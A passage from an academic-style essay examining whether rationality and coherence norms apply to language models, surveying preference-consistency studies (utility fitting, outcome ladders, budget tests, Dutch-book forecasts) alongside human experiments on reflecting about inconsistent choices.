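| Most likely answer | Gains $40 every time | Gains $40 every time |
| Random draw | Breaks even on average | Gains about $20 on average and never loses |

Goldstein's remark is plausible if the agent is the whole model and its answers are fixed. It fails if the agent is a single session. It also fails if the model answers at random, because the bookmaker then profits only from seeing prices across sessions, which no single session could compare.

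A model might be able to protect itself from a money pump without any memory. Goldstein's prompt about preferences lists all three actions before asking about two of them, so a model with room to reason could work out which complete ordering is most likely and answer from that. If it did this in every session, its answers would all follow A, B, C even though it couldn't see its answers from other sessions. Goldstein considers models that commit to their best hypothesis in this way, and replies that training discourages such certainty. But a model that has written "my ranking is A, B, C" can be almost certain of its next answer even if it wasn't certain of the ranking beforehand. To this extent the conflict is less hidden than Ines's. The betting prompt doesn't help the model in this way, because it names only the proposition the model has to price.

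### Whether coherence requirements apply to models

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call something arational if the norms of rationality do not apply to it, and irrational if they apply and it fails to meet them. A toaster, for example, is arational because it has no beliefs that could be incoherent. They grant for the sake of argument that language models represent the world, but point out that this is not enough for belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not.

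Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because its internal states succeed when they help to predict text, whether or not they are true. If people then train the model further by rewarding truthful answers, truth can become part of what its internal states are supposed to achieve. They conclude that coherence norms apply to some language models but not to others. Their argument concerns belief and does not cover what would make a state of a model count as a preference.

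They also propose to measure a model's credence by the share of probability it gives to answers that mean "yes". This changes the verdict on one of Goldstein's examples. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". Its most likely answers are "no", "no" and "yes", which contradict one another, but 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 are coherent credences. An evaluator will therefore find an inconsistency only when reading the model's beliefs from its words rather than from the probabilities.

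Goldstein objects that these probabilities do not work like beliefs. A person's beliefs combine with their desires to determine how attractive each option is, whereas a model's word probabilities lead directly to words. Goldstein also argues that we can treat human incoherence as noise or bias around underlying beliefs and desires, but that word probabilities better explain a model's choices. This last step is doubtful, because a complete account of someone's neurons would also explain their choices, and we would not conclude that they had no desires. The test should be whether attributing beliefs and desires to a model helps us predict its behaviour, which depends on how widespread its inconsistencies are.

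Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare language models to unfamiliar cultures, whose behaviour has often puzzled social scientists. They recommend a pragmatic and pluralist approach, in which we sometimes call strange behaviour irrational and sometimes explain it in other terms. For example, a model that always chose the option named first would choose A when asked "A or B?", B when asked "B or C?", and C when asked "C or A?". It would be more useful to describe this habit than to say that the model has cyclic preferences.

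*Rationality and Synchronic Identity* (Hedden 2019) defends another kind of pluralism, about agents themselves. It considers cases in which it is unclear whether there is one agent at a given time or several, rejects the usual ways of counting, and concludes that there are far more agents than we normally notice. Which of them we should evaluate depends on our purposes. A company that uses a model to rank thousands of job applicants in separate sessions has good reason to evaluate the model as a whole, because a preference cycle could make its decisions depend on which applicants it happened to compare. Someone who asks the model once for holiday advice may care only about that session.

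These purposes do not change what the model can detect. If the company treats the whole model as the agent, it may find a real conflict, but it cannot blame a single session for missing that conflict when the session had no access to the other answers. The company could, however, give the model a file of its earlier rankings and require it to read the file before each new comparison.

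## What consistency tests of language model preferences measure

A company that plans to have a model rank job applicants in separate sessions would want to know how often the answers will conflict. Researchers have tested models for such conflicts, but the tests count different things as a conflict, so results that seem to disagree can both be correct. In one study, the chance that three outcomes formed a preference cycle was below 1 per cent for the largest models. In another, models kept a series of graded outcomes in order only about 60 per cent of the time.

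### From single letters to a utility function

Many later studies build on the procedure that Mazeika and colleagues used to turn thousands of one-letter answers into a score:

1. The experimenter names two outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asks which the model would prefer.
2. The model answers the same prompt ten times in separate sessions. The experimenter then swaps the outcomes, so that option A becomes option B, and collects more answers.
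3. The share of answers that favour x, over both orders, counts as the probability that the model prefers x to y.
4. A computer gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and adjusts these numbers to match the recorded probabilities as closely as possible. The formula is P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
5. The experimenter checks how often the fitted utilities predict choices that the computer did not use for the fit, and how often three outcomes drawn at random form a cycle.

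For example, if x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Each session in this experiment contains only two outcomes. Only the experimenter sees the other comparisons, the effect of swapping the order, and the fitted utilities. Even so, as models grew larger, the utilities fit their choices better and cycles became very rare. Coin tosses would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict an outcome's utility from the activity inside a large model as it processed that outcome, which suggests that the ranking is not just the experimenter's construction. A ranking inside the model would also explain why choices agree across sessions with no shared memory, since every session runs on the same network.

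A low rate of cycles is less impressive if most of the comparisons are easy. The outcomes range from receiving $1 to saving a child from a terminal illness, and even an agent with very rough preferences would rank most groups of three of these without a cycle. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of preferences among films, uses two benchmarks to allow for this. One is a coin toss, and the other is a simulated chooser that has a single ranking but makes random errors, mostly between films it rates about equally.

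Swapping the order of the options matters because some models favour a position. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt does not allow "neither". When they counted such answers as a 50–50 preference, the fitted utilities predicted other choices better. Averaging over both orders also removes the false cycle that appears when a model always chooses the option named first.

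### How averaging can create a ranking

An average can be consistent even if none of the answers behind it are. Suppose a model compares A, B and C under two conditions, with these probabilities:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Most likely answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Condition 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | B over A, A over C, C over B |
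| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

There is a cycle in each condition, but the averages fit the ranking A, B, C.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in real models. The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions of moral violations, such as disloyalty and unfairness, and asked which was worse. The violations concerned seven principles, which make 21 pairs. Each model compared all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, so they did not need repeated trials.

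In 36 of the 60 sets, the most likely answers fitted a single ranking. Random answers to 21 comparisons would do so only about once in 416 tries. But most of the rankings were weak, since only 8 sets passed a stricter test that required a probability of at least 0.9 for every answer the ranking predicts. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the comparisons that violated it.

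When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Yet for three of these models, the average ranking matched none of its sets. Some variation between sets may be reasonable, because a serious betrayal might be worse than a serious unfairness even if a trivial betrayal is not worse than a trivial unfairness. But differences in severity cannot explain why a ranking changes when the same two descriptions appear in the opposite order.

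### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues doubt that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes shows much about a model's values. They think coherent values should extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to the original, it should prefer the improved version to B.

They therefore arranged the seven versions of each statement as a ladder, in which a change in one property makes each outcome better than the last. One ladder concerns ten minutes of human happiness. The bottom rung is a faint flicker of contentment, the middle rung is the original outcome from the earlier study, and the top rung is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt. With 100 ladders and 30 fixed statements for comparison, each model has 3,000 curves, each showing how often it chose the seven rungs over one of those statements. A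 curve passes if it never falls, as in these two illustrations from the paper:

| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because of the small dip at the fifth rung. The test is strict, since with 20 answers per rung a single different answer can make a curve fail. In a real example from Ajayi and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between each rung of the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. It became less likely to choose the human's happiness from the third rung to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh. Each session presented only one level of happiness and the alligator, so only the experimenters could see that more happiness had made the model less willing to choose it.

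The test also depends on a judgement about which rungs are better. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the property to vary and wrote the rungs, and human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision. Ajayi and colleagues then kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 agreed with the intended order in at least 95 per cent of paired comparisons and reproduced it exactly when it saw all seven rungs together. They also checked whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 of 146 ladders clearly passed and 22 clearly failed, but the researchers kept the 115 with inconclusive results. A model that preferred quiet contentment to overwhelming joy could fail the main test because it disagreed with the models that wrote and screened the ladder, even if its preferences were coherent.

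The researchers can reply that the models they tested mostly accepted the order of the rungs. When the models compared two rungs of a ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. Neighbouring rungs make up 6 of the 21 pairs on a ladder, so even if all the disagreements were about neighbours, the models would still have chosen the higher rung in about 90 per cent of those comparisons. Most of the failures therefore seem to be conflicts among a model's own answers.

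The GPT-5.4 family gave these results:

| Share of curves that never fall | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, which counts against the idea that coherence simply rises with scale. All three models did better with reasoning, which means writing out their thoughts before answering. Reasoning also raised Opus 4.6's score from 76.0 to 80.1 per cent, but it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Each session still sees only one comparison, so the gains cannot come from checking answers against one another. They may arise because reasoning leads separate sessions to weigh the options similarly.

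A model with a flat curve can also score high, so a high score does not always indicate finely ordered preferences. A model that would always save the alligator chooses happiness 0 per cent of the time on every rung, and one that always answers "A" chooses it 50 per cent of the time, because each option is A in half the trials. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, but only 58 per cent of its curves showed a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model.

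### Dips, cycles and random errors

Suppose a model chooses the fourth rung over the alligator 90 per cent of the time, the fifth rung over the alligator 80 per cent of the time, and the fifth rung over the fourth 70 per cent of the time. Its curve dips, but its preferences do not form a cycle, because it usually chooses the fifth rung over the fourth and either rung over the alligator. They would form a cycle only if the curve fell from above one half to below it. This is one reason Mazeika and colleagues could find few cycles while Ajayi and colleagues found many failures.

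The dip violates a more demanding condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Let p(i,k) be the probability that the model chooses i over k. The condition requires that p(i,k) ≥ max(p(i,j), p(j,k)) whenever p(i,j) and p(j,k) are both at least 1/2. If i is the fifth rung, j the fourth and k the alligator, p(i,k) should be at least 0.9, but it is 0.8, a shortfall of 0.1.

A shortfall in recorded answers can be due to chance, because researchers can ask a model the same question only a finite number of times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests whether chance alone could explain the shortfalls of seven models. In four tasks with 50 items each, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The study averages the shortfall over groups of three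 items and compares it with the shortfall of simulated choosers. Each simulated chooser has one ranking and makes more errors the closer two items are, but the simulation assumes no particular formula for the error rate.

In nearly all cases, the real models had larger shortfalls than the simulated choosers. The violations remained when the study used only answers to one prompt wording and option order, so mixing prompts cannot explain them. In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Each query named two of these people, and only the experimenters could compare all three answers.

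The test rules out a single ranking with the same kind of random error for every item, but not the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it lets some utilities vary more than others. Suppose A has an average utility of 4 and a standard deviation of 7, B has an average of 3, C has an average of 0, and B and C each have a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives a probability of 0.56 for A over B and 0.98 for B over C, but only 0.71 for A over C, so a single set of utilities can produce a large shortfall. The formula could not produce the cycle with the athlete, however, because the option with the higher average utility always wins more often.

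The study proposes that a model mixes several rankings that are each consistent, like those of the voters whose majorities form a cycle. Mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But the same method found the equivalent of nearly five rankings in OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations. Cities have only one correct order by population, so it is implausible that these rankings reflect five sets of values. Patchy knowledge or competing rules of thumb could also produce several rankings, so a mixture is not good evidence of several sets of preferences.

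### Choices that a simple rule can settle

Models do much better when the options share a scale. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. One option might have a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. A model can combine the two numbers with a rule, such as subtracting half the standard deviation from the return, whereas there is no equally obvious rule for comparing happiness with alligators. If every session applies the same rule to the investments, the choices will be transitive even though no session sees another.

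The same models did worse when the presentation changed. How strongly a model favoured an investment could change when that investment was moved to another position or when a third, clearly worse investment was added. Within a session, the model can recognise that the third investment is a bad one, but it cannot observe what it would have answered without it. According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of preference mostly stays the same while its strength changes, so the effect is visible only when two options are nearly equal.

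Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested transitivity and other axioms of expected utility theory and found that models complied more often when they could reason first. Some of their questions set a clear goal, which makes it easier for separate sessions to settle on the same rule. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, got much weaker results with less familiar choices. They asked eight models about trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, loss of computing power and other matters specific to AI, and only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and topic showed meaningful coherence.

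### Budgets and Afriat's theorem

Economists can also look for inconsistency in how someone spends a budget. Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend each week on apples and loaves:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket chosen | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 10 | 8 |
| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | 10 | 8 |

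In week 1, the shopper took the basket with more bread although the other basket would have left 2 unspent. In week 2, they did the reverse. If more food is always better, no single ranking of baskets explains both choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids this pattern, including longer chains of such choices.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends this axiom for testing language models because of a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Afriat proved that a finite set of budget choices satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every chosen basket the best affordable one. So if a model passes, no further test of the same choices could show that it failed to maximise a utility function. The experimenter gives the model one set of prices and one budget per session, then compares the baskets across sessions.

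The critical cost efficiency index is a common measure of how far someone departs from the axiom. We count a basket as an alternative only if it costs no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e, up to 1, below which the conflict disappears. In the example, the shopper spent 10 each time and each rejected basket costs 8, so the index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

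The index can also be 1 when the choices violate the axiom. This would happen if the second basket had cost exactly 10 in week 1, because even the smallest reduction in e would have removed it as an alternative. Andrews proves that experimenters can avoid this problem by drawing prices at random, provided the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on current prices and income. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract, but they can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

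Andrews reports that in an earlier experiment GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997 in choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others, higher than people scored in similar experiments. But the experiment used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. Someone who always spent half their money on each good would score even higher, exactly 1, because this habit maximises the product of the two quantities. They would not need to remember earlier budgets or think about which good they wanted.

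Andrews advises experimenters to give the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a household buying groceries, and to test for consistency only within that role. It is not clear why the choices a model makes as a cautious pensioner should be consistent with those it makes as a venture capitalist. But Andrews does count it as a violation if a model's choices conflict because the same problem was worded differently. This standard is reasonable for a model that would recognise the two wordings as equivalent, though the model cannot compare them in a session that includes only one.

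Developers could also use the scores in training to penalise inconsistent choices. But Andrews emphasises that a model can pass every test and still have terrible goals.

### Estimates of what a user wants

Some systems use a language model to estimate how much a user would pay for something, based on the user's description of their preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such estimates are consistent with each other. Suppose one flight costs $300 and another costs $400. In separate queries, the model estimates that the user would pay up to $500 for the first and $650 for the second. The user would then gain $200 from the first flight and $250 from the second, so the price of the second could rise by $50 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model is asked for this amount directly in a third query and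 answers $120, no single set of dollar values is consistent with all three answers.

Ford and colleagues tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels and found large inconsistencies, especially between the two types of question. They averaged repeated answers to each question and used a statistical test that allows for the remaining random variation, so noise alone does not explain the inconsistencies. Each query included the user's description but none of the model's other estimates.

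These conflicts are easier to interpret than a cycle in a model's own preferences, because the answers are estimates of something outside the model. If the user has a fixed dollar value for each flight, at least one of the answers is wrong. The user therefore has grounds for complaint even if no session could have noticed the conflict. (People do not always have such neat values, in which case the fault may lie partly in asking for them.)

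### Rankings that do not motivate

A coherent ranking may have little influence on what a model does outside the test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other models judged the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome went with each.

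When the models wrote for an outcome they had ranked highly, they produced the better piece only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When they were told directly to make an effort, they produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time, so they were capable of writing better. If they had cared about the outcomes, they should have done so for the ones they ranked highly.

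The fitted utilities did not predict effort, so an evaluator should not assume that a model will pursue whatever it ranks highly. This may be because developers train models to work equally hard for every client, as a good professional does. The result does not show that the models were indifferent to the outcomes, since they wrote worse when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful. That work won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no named cause.

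Models can also be poor at describing their own preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* infers from models' medical decisions how heavily they weigh different errors. Many models were fairly coherent but had significant trouble reporting these priorities accurately or adopting a user's instead. Asking a model for its ranking therefore can't replace recording its choices.

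### What a score supports

In the main tests, the experimenter had information that no single session had:

| Test | What one query could see | What only the experimenter could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Two outcomes | Other pairs, both orders, fitted utilities |
| Wasson and colleagues | Two moral violations | The full set of 21 pairs, and the reversed order |
| Ajayi and colleagues | One rung and one fixed statement | The other six rungs against the same statement |
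| *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* | Two items | Every group of three |
| Buchanan and Foster | One menu of investments | The same investments in other menus and positions |
| Andrews's budget test | One set of prices | The baskets chosen at other prices |
| Ford and colleagues | The user's description and one or two items | The other estimates for the same user |
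| Zhou and Ackerman | One task and one promised outcome | The fitted ranking and the competing piece of work |

Unlike these tests, *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* examines the values a model expresses within a single session. With standard prompts, those values did not correlate the way people's values do. But this result compares the model with a human pattern, and someone with unusual values may still be coherent.

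A score from separate sessions is good evidence about a model's output. A company that uses questions, wording and settings similar to those in the test can expect a similar rate of conflict. It should look at unaveraged scores, because each applicant gets one answer rather than the average of twenty.

To show that the output reflects preferences, the experimenter also has to rule out simpler explanations, such as a habit of answering "A" or splitting every budget in half. It helps if the inferred preferences predict what the model does in other settings, which they did not do in the writing experiment. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model that is sensitive to the order of the options may have no settled preference about that question rather than conflicting ones.

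The scores are even weaker evidence about rationality. If the whole model counts as the agent, reliably cyclic answers may violate a coherence requirement, but as with Ines, they do not show that the agent overlooked anything it could have found.

Ajayi and colleagues give a reason to care about coherence that does not depend on what the model could have known. They argue that we can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are reasonable and consistent across choices. If we cannot predict its choice in one situation from its choice in a related one, we cannot rely on it or cooperate with it in situations we have not tested. A pharmacist who forgets each prescription once it is filled may be blameless for giving contradictory advice, but customers still have good reason to go elsewhere.

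The argument is strongest against erratic agents, because some incoherent agents are easy to predict. Ines's preferences form a cycle, but the nurse can predict her choices because Ines always gives the same answer about each pair of holidays. GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest score of any model in the ladder study, with 10.1 per cent of its curves passing, yet knowing the rung helped to predict its choices on 99 per cent of the ladders. Someone who relied on this model would know roughly how it responds to better and worse outcomes, but could not count on it to favour a slightly better outcome over a slightly worse one. That unreliability could be enough for the company with thousands of similar applicants to reject the model, whether or not it has preferences.

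## What happens when the agent is shown its inconsistency

So far, the nurse has kept her notes to herself. Suppose she now writes Ines's three preferences on a card and hands it to her. Ines might decide that she was wrong about the city, insist that all three preferences still seem right, or lose interest and hand the card back. Her reaction would be new evidence about her preferences, and under one definition it determines whether they were irrational.

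### Irrational by the agent's own standards

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler call behaviour irrational for a person if they would want to change it after someone analysed it for them. If two people make the same choices and only one would regret them after an explanation, the choices are irrational for that person alone. Worsnip's transparency test is similar, but it concerns what anyone with certain attitudes would be disposed to do if fully aware of them, rather than how one particular person would respond.

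A conflict can meet this definition even if the agent had no way of finding it. If Ines would want to change a preference after reading the card, her cycle was irrational for her all along. But the definition needs a limit on what the analysis may include. The doctor who prescribed drug A would want to change the prescription if someone told her that drug B was the cure, and Pierre would reconsider his travel plans if someone gave him a map. They would both be responding to a new fact about the world, so their reactions would not show that they had been irrational before. The analysis should therefore include only the agent's own attitudes and reasoning that the agent can follow. (Even Ines's card contains something she didn't know, so a strict reader of the equal-information condition might object to that too.)

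Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that when someone pointed out a cycle in his preferences, he felt much as he did when someone pointed out a contradiction in his beliefs. Looking at the three preferences side by side, he found that at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". His wording leaves open whether he never had a cycle, because one of the three was never a preference, or had one and repaired it when he looked.

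### People who stand by their choices

Savage also changed his mind about a problem that the economist Maurice Allais put to him in 1952. We can describe it as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice 1, safe option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Choice 1, risky option | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Choice 2, safe option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
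| Choice 2, risky option | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage first preferred the safe option in choice 1 and the risky one in choice 2. He then noticed that within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever option he took. If he ignored them, as his sure-thing principle requires, the two choices were identical. He decided his second preference was an error and reversed it. Allais thought the original pattern was reasonable.

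In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of this problem with imaginary money. Each person then read an argument against their choice and chose again. Few changed their minds, and the pattern that Savage considered an error remained the most common. In a later version with 147 people and real payments, 32 of the 60 people who had violated the principle obeyed it after reading Savage's side. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it violated it after reading Allais's side, so the share of violators stayed at about 41 per cent.

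On Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition, violating the sure-thing principle was irrational for the 32 people who stopped doing so, but obeying it was equally irrational for the 33 who switched to violating it. Someone who thinks the principle binds everyone will see this as an objection to the definition. The switches also show that a person's reaction can depend on which argument the evaluator offers.

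### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people choose their own standards before showing them any conflict. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They looked at general rules, including transitivity, and decided for each one whether they would rather have the rule make a choice for them or make the choice themselves. This decision could affect what they earned.
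2. They made 33 choices among lotteries, many of them from problems that had produced violations in earlier studies.
3. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had selected, they saw the rule and the choices on one screen, with a neutral explanation. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both, or leave everything as it was.

To test whether people were just agreeing with the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of every rule. Under the reverse of transitivity, for example, if you choose A over B and B over C, you must choose C over A. People selected the genuine rules about 85 per cent of the time and the reversed ones only about 10 per cent. But people who had selected a rule still broke it 30 per cent of the time, more often than those who had not (24 per cent).

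They responded to the conflicts as follows:

| Response | All six rules (468 conflicts) | Transitivity (41 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 5% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 17% | 33% |
| Did something else | 3% | 12% | 11% |

The transitivity results suggest that many people regard their own preference cycles as mistakes. Responses to the reversed rule, which required a cycle, support this. In 22 conflicts with that rule, nobody changed their choices to create the cycle, and people dropped the rule half the time.

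The cases where people changed nothing are harder to interpret. The most popular rule, which 90 per cent selected, says to take a lottery if, whatever amount you name, it gives a better chance of winning more than that. Hardly anyone would reject this on reflection, yet people left 49 per cent of its violations in place. They may not have understood the explanation, or may have been tired. In another version of the experiment, where making one's own choice cost $1, people left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. So we cannot infer that someone who does nothing about a conflict endorses it.

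A change does not always reveal an earlier mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested 500 people online on the independence axiom, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its reverse in 31 per cent. Some may have been deferring to whatever rule they saw. One participant reported switching every inconsistent choice to match the rule and added that these had been the hardest choices, so this person may have had no settled preference to correct.

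### Beliefs that do not come to mind together

These subjects could remember their lottery choices but had little reason to compare them. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, studied conflicts among beliefs that people rarely think about at the same time. Each of 500 people answered one of four sets of three questions. In one set, the questions were whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Half the people answered in that order and half in reverse, so the second group had just thought about mammals and hair when they were asked whether whales have hair.

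Of those asked about the particular case first, 20.5 per cent gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 per cent of those asked the general question first. The count was conservative, because anyone who answered "I don't know" to any question counted as consistent. Everyone then saw their three answers together and could ask to revise them. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to ask.

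People can give inconsistent answers without having inconsistent beliefs if they change how they interpret a question. Someone might say that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks don't, and that male ducks are ducks. They probably took the first question to be about species of duck. In a second experiment with 274 people, Sommer and Lombrozo used both kinds of question and asked people why they had or hadn't revised their answers. Among those who had answered questions like the one on ducks inconsistently, 87 per cent blamed their interpretation of the question and only 8 per cent blamed their answers. For questions like the one on whales, 56 per cent blamed their interpretation and 42 per cent their answers.

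Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that at least 8 per cent of the people in this experiment had inconsistent beliefs about the whale-type questions. These people gave conflicting answers, chose to revise them, and said the answers had been wrong. A much larger share, 21.9 per cent, gave inconsistent answers to such questions. Without the follow-up, an evaluator would have counted many changes of interpretation as conflicts of belief.

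The people in these experiments already had all the beliefs they needed to find the conflict, and they had given their answers within minutes of one another, so they were more like the shopper with the notebook than like Ines.

### A guaranteed profit from a model's forecasts

Showing an agent the related questions is also a form of disclosure, even if the agent never sees its earlier answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) compares the forecasts a model makes in separate sessions with those it makes when it sees several questions together. Each model received a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, measured in standard deviations, and gave probabilities about its next return. That return could fall into one of four ranges (below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and above 1). The ranges and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain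 ones.

To measure how badly the 14 answers conflict, Andrews and Sarkar calculate the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee:

1. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 if it does not.
2. The bookmaker chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. A bet costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens, so it gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in range j.
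3. The sizes of the stakes, ignoring minus signs, may add up to at most 1. Otherwise the bookmaker could increase any sure profit without limit by betting more.
4. A computer finds the stakes that make t as large as possible, where the bookmaker's total gain is at least t in every range.

This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly because it involves only weighted sums. The largest t is 0 if the probabilities are coherent and positive if they are not. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to a return from −1 to 1. The last figure should have been the sum of the other two, which is 0.7833. The best plan for the bookmaker is to put a third of his total stake on each of these events:

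| Bet | Money now | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buys "−1 to 0" | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys "0 to 1" | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sells "−1 to 1" | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later payments cancel out, so he keeps 0.0111 per unit staked. This is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. The probabilities add up correctly if we raise the two smaller ones by 0.0111 each and lower the largest by the same amount.

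Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the 14 questions in independent queries, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit was small, at 0.0021, but rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of it, and the profit was at least 0.01 in 6 of the 100 cases. Fourteen other models were less coherent, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.1994.

Random variation explains little of the conflict among GPT-OSS-120B's answers. The researchers asked every question five times, and 95 per cent of the answers were identical all five times. Averaging the repeats reduced the profit only modestly. The model therefore had stable dispositions to give mutually inconsistent forecasts, much as Ines has three stable preferences.

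The profit fell when the model was asked about an event and its opposite in the same query, which lets it check that the two probabilities add up to 1. The profit rose when each query paired events that were more loosely related. When all 14 questions appeared in one query, the profit fell almost to zero, and rounding could explain most of what remained.

A model that sees the whole list can choose probabilities for the four ranges and add them to get the other ten answers. It could also estimate all four probabilities before answering a single question, just as it could rank all the options before comparing two of them.

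But telling the model to do something like this did not help. In one version, Andrews and Sarkar told it to count the past returns in each range, use the proportions as starting estimates, and then apply its judgement. This increased the profit considerably. Giving the model the proportions already calculated reduced the profit.

Irrelevant remarks also increased the profit, sometimes by a factor of ten. One of the worst was a note from the user that their gut feeling was about 70 per cent. Repeating the same remark in every session can make a model inconsistent even if its answers involve no randomness, because it may move its probabilities for both an event and its opposite towards 0.7, when the two should add up to 1.

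The near-perfect result for the full list comes from one model, which Andrews and Sarkar chose partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. The result also concerns forecasts rather than preferences. Once the model has settled on a few of the 14 answers, addition determines most of them, but an agent with a preference cycle has to decide which preference to give up.

### Conflicts that repetition does not remove

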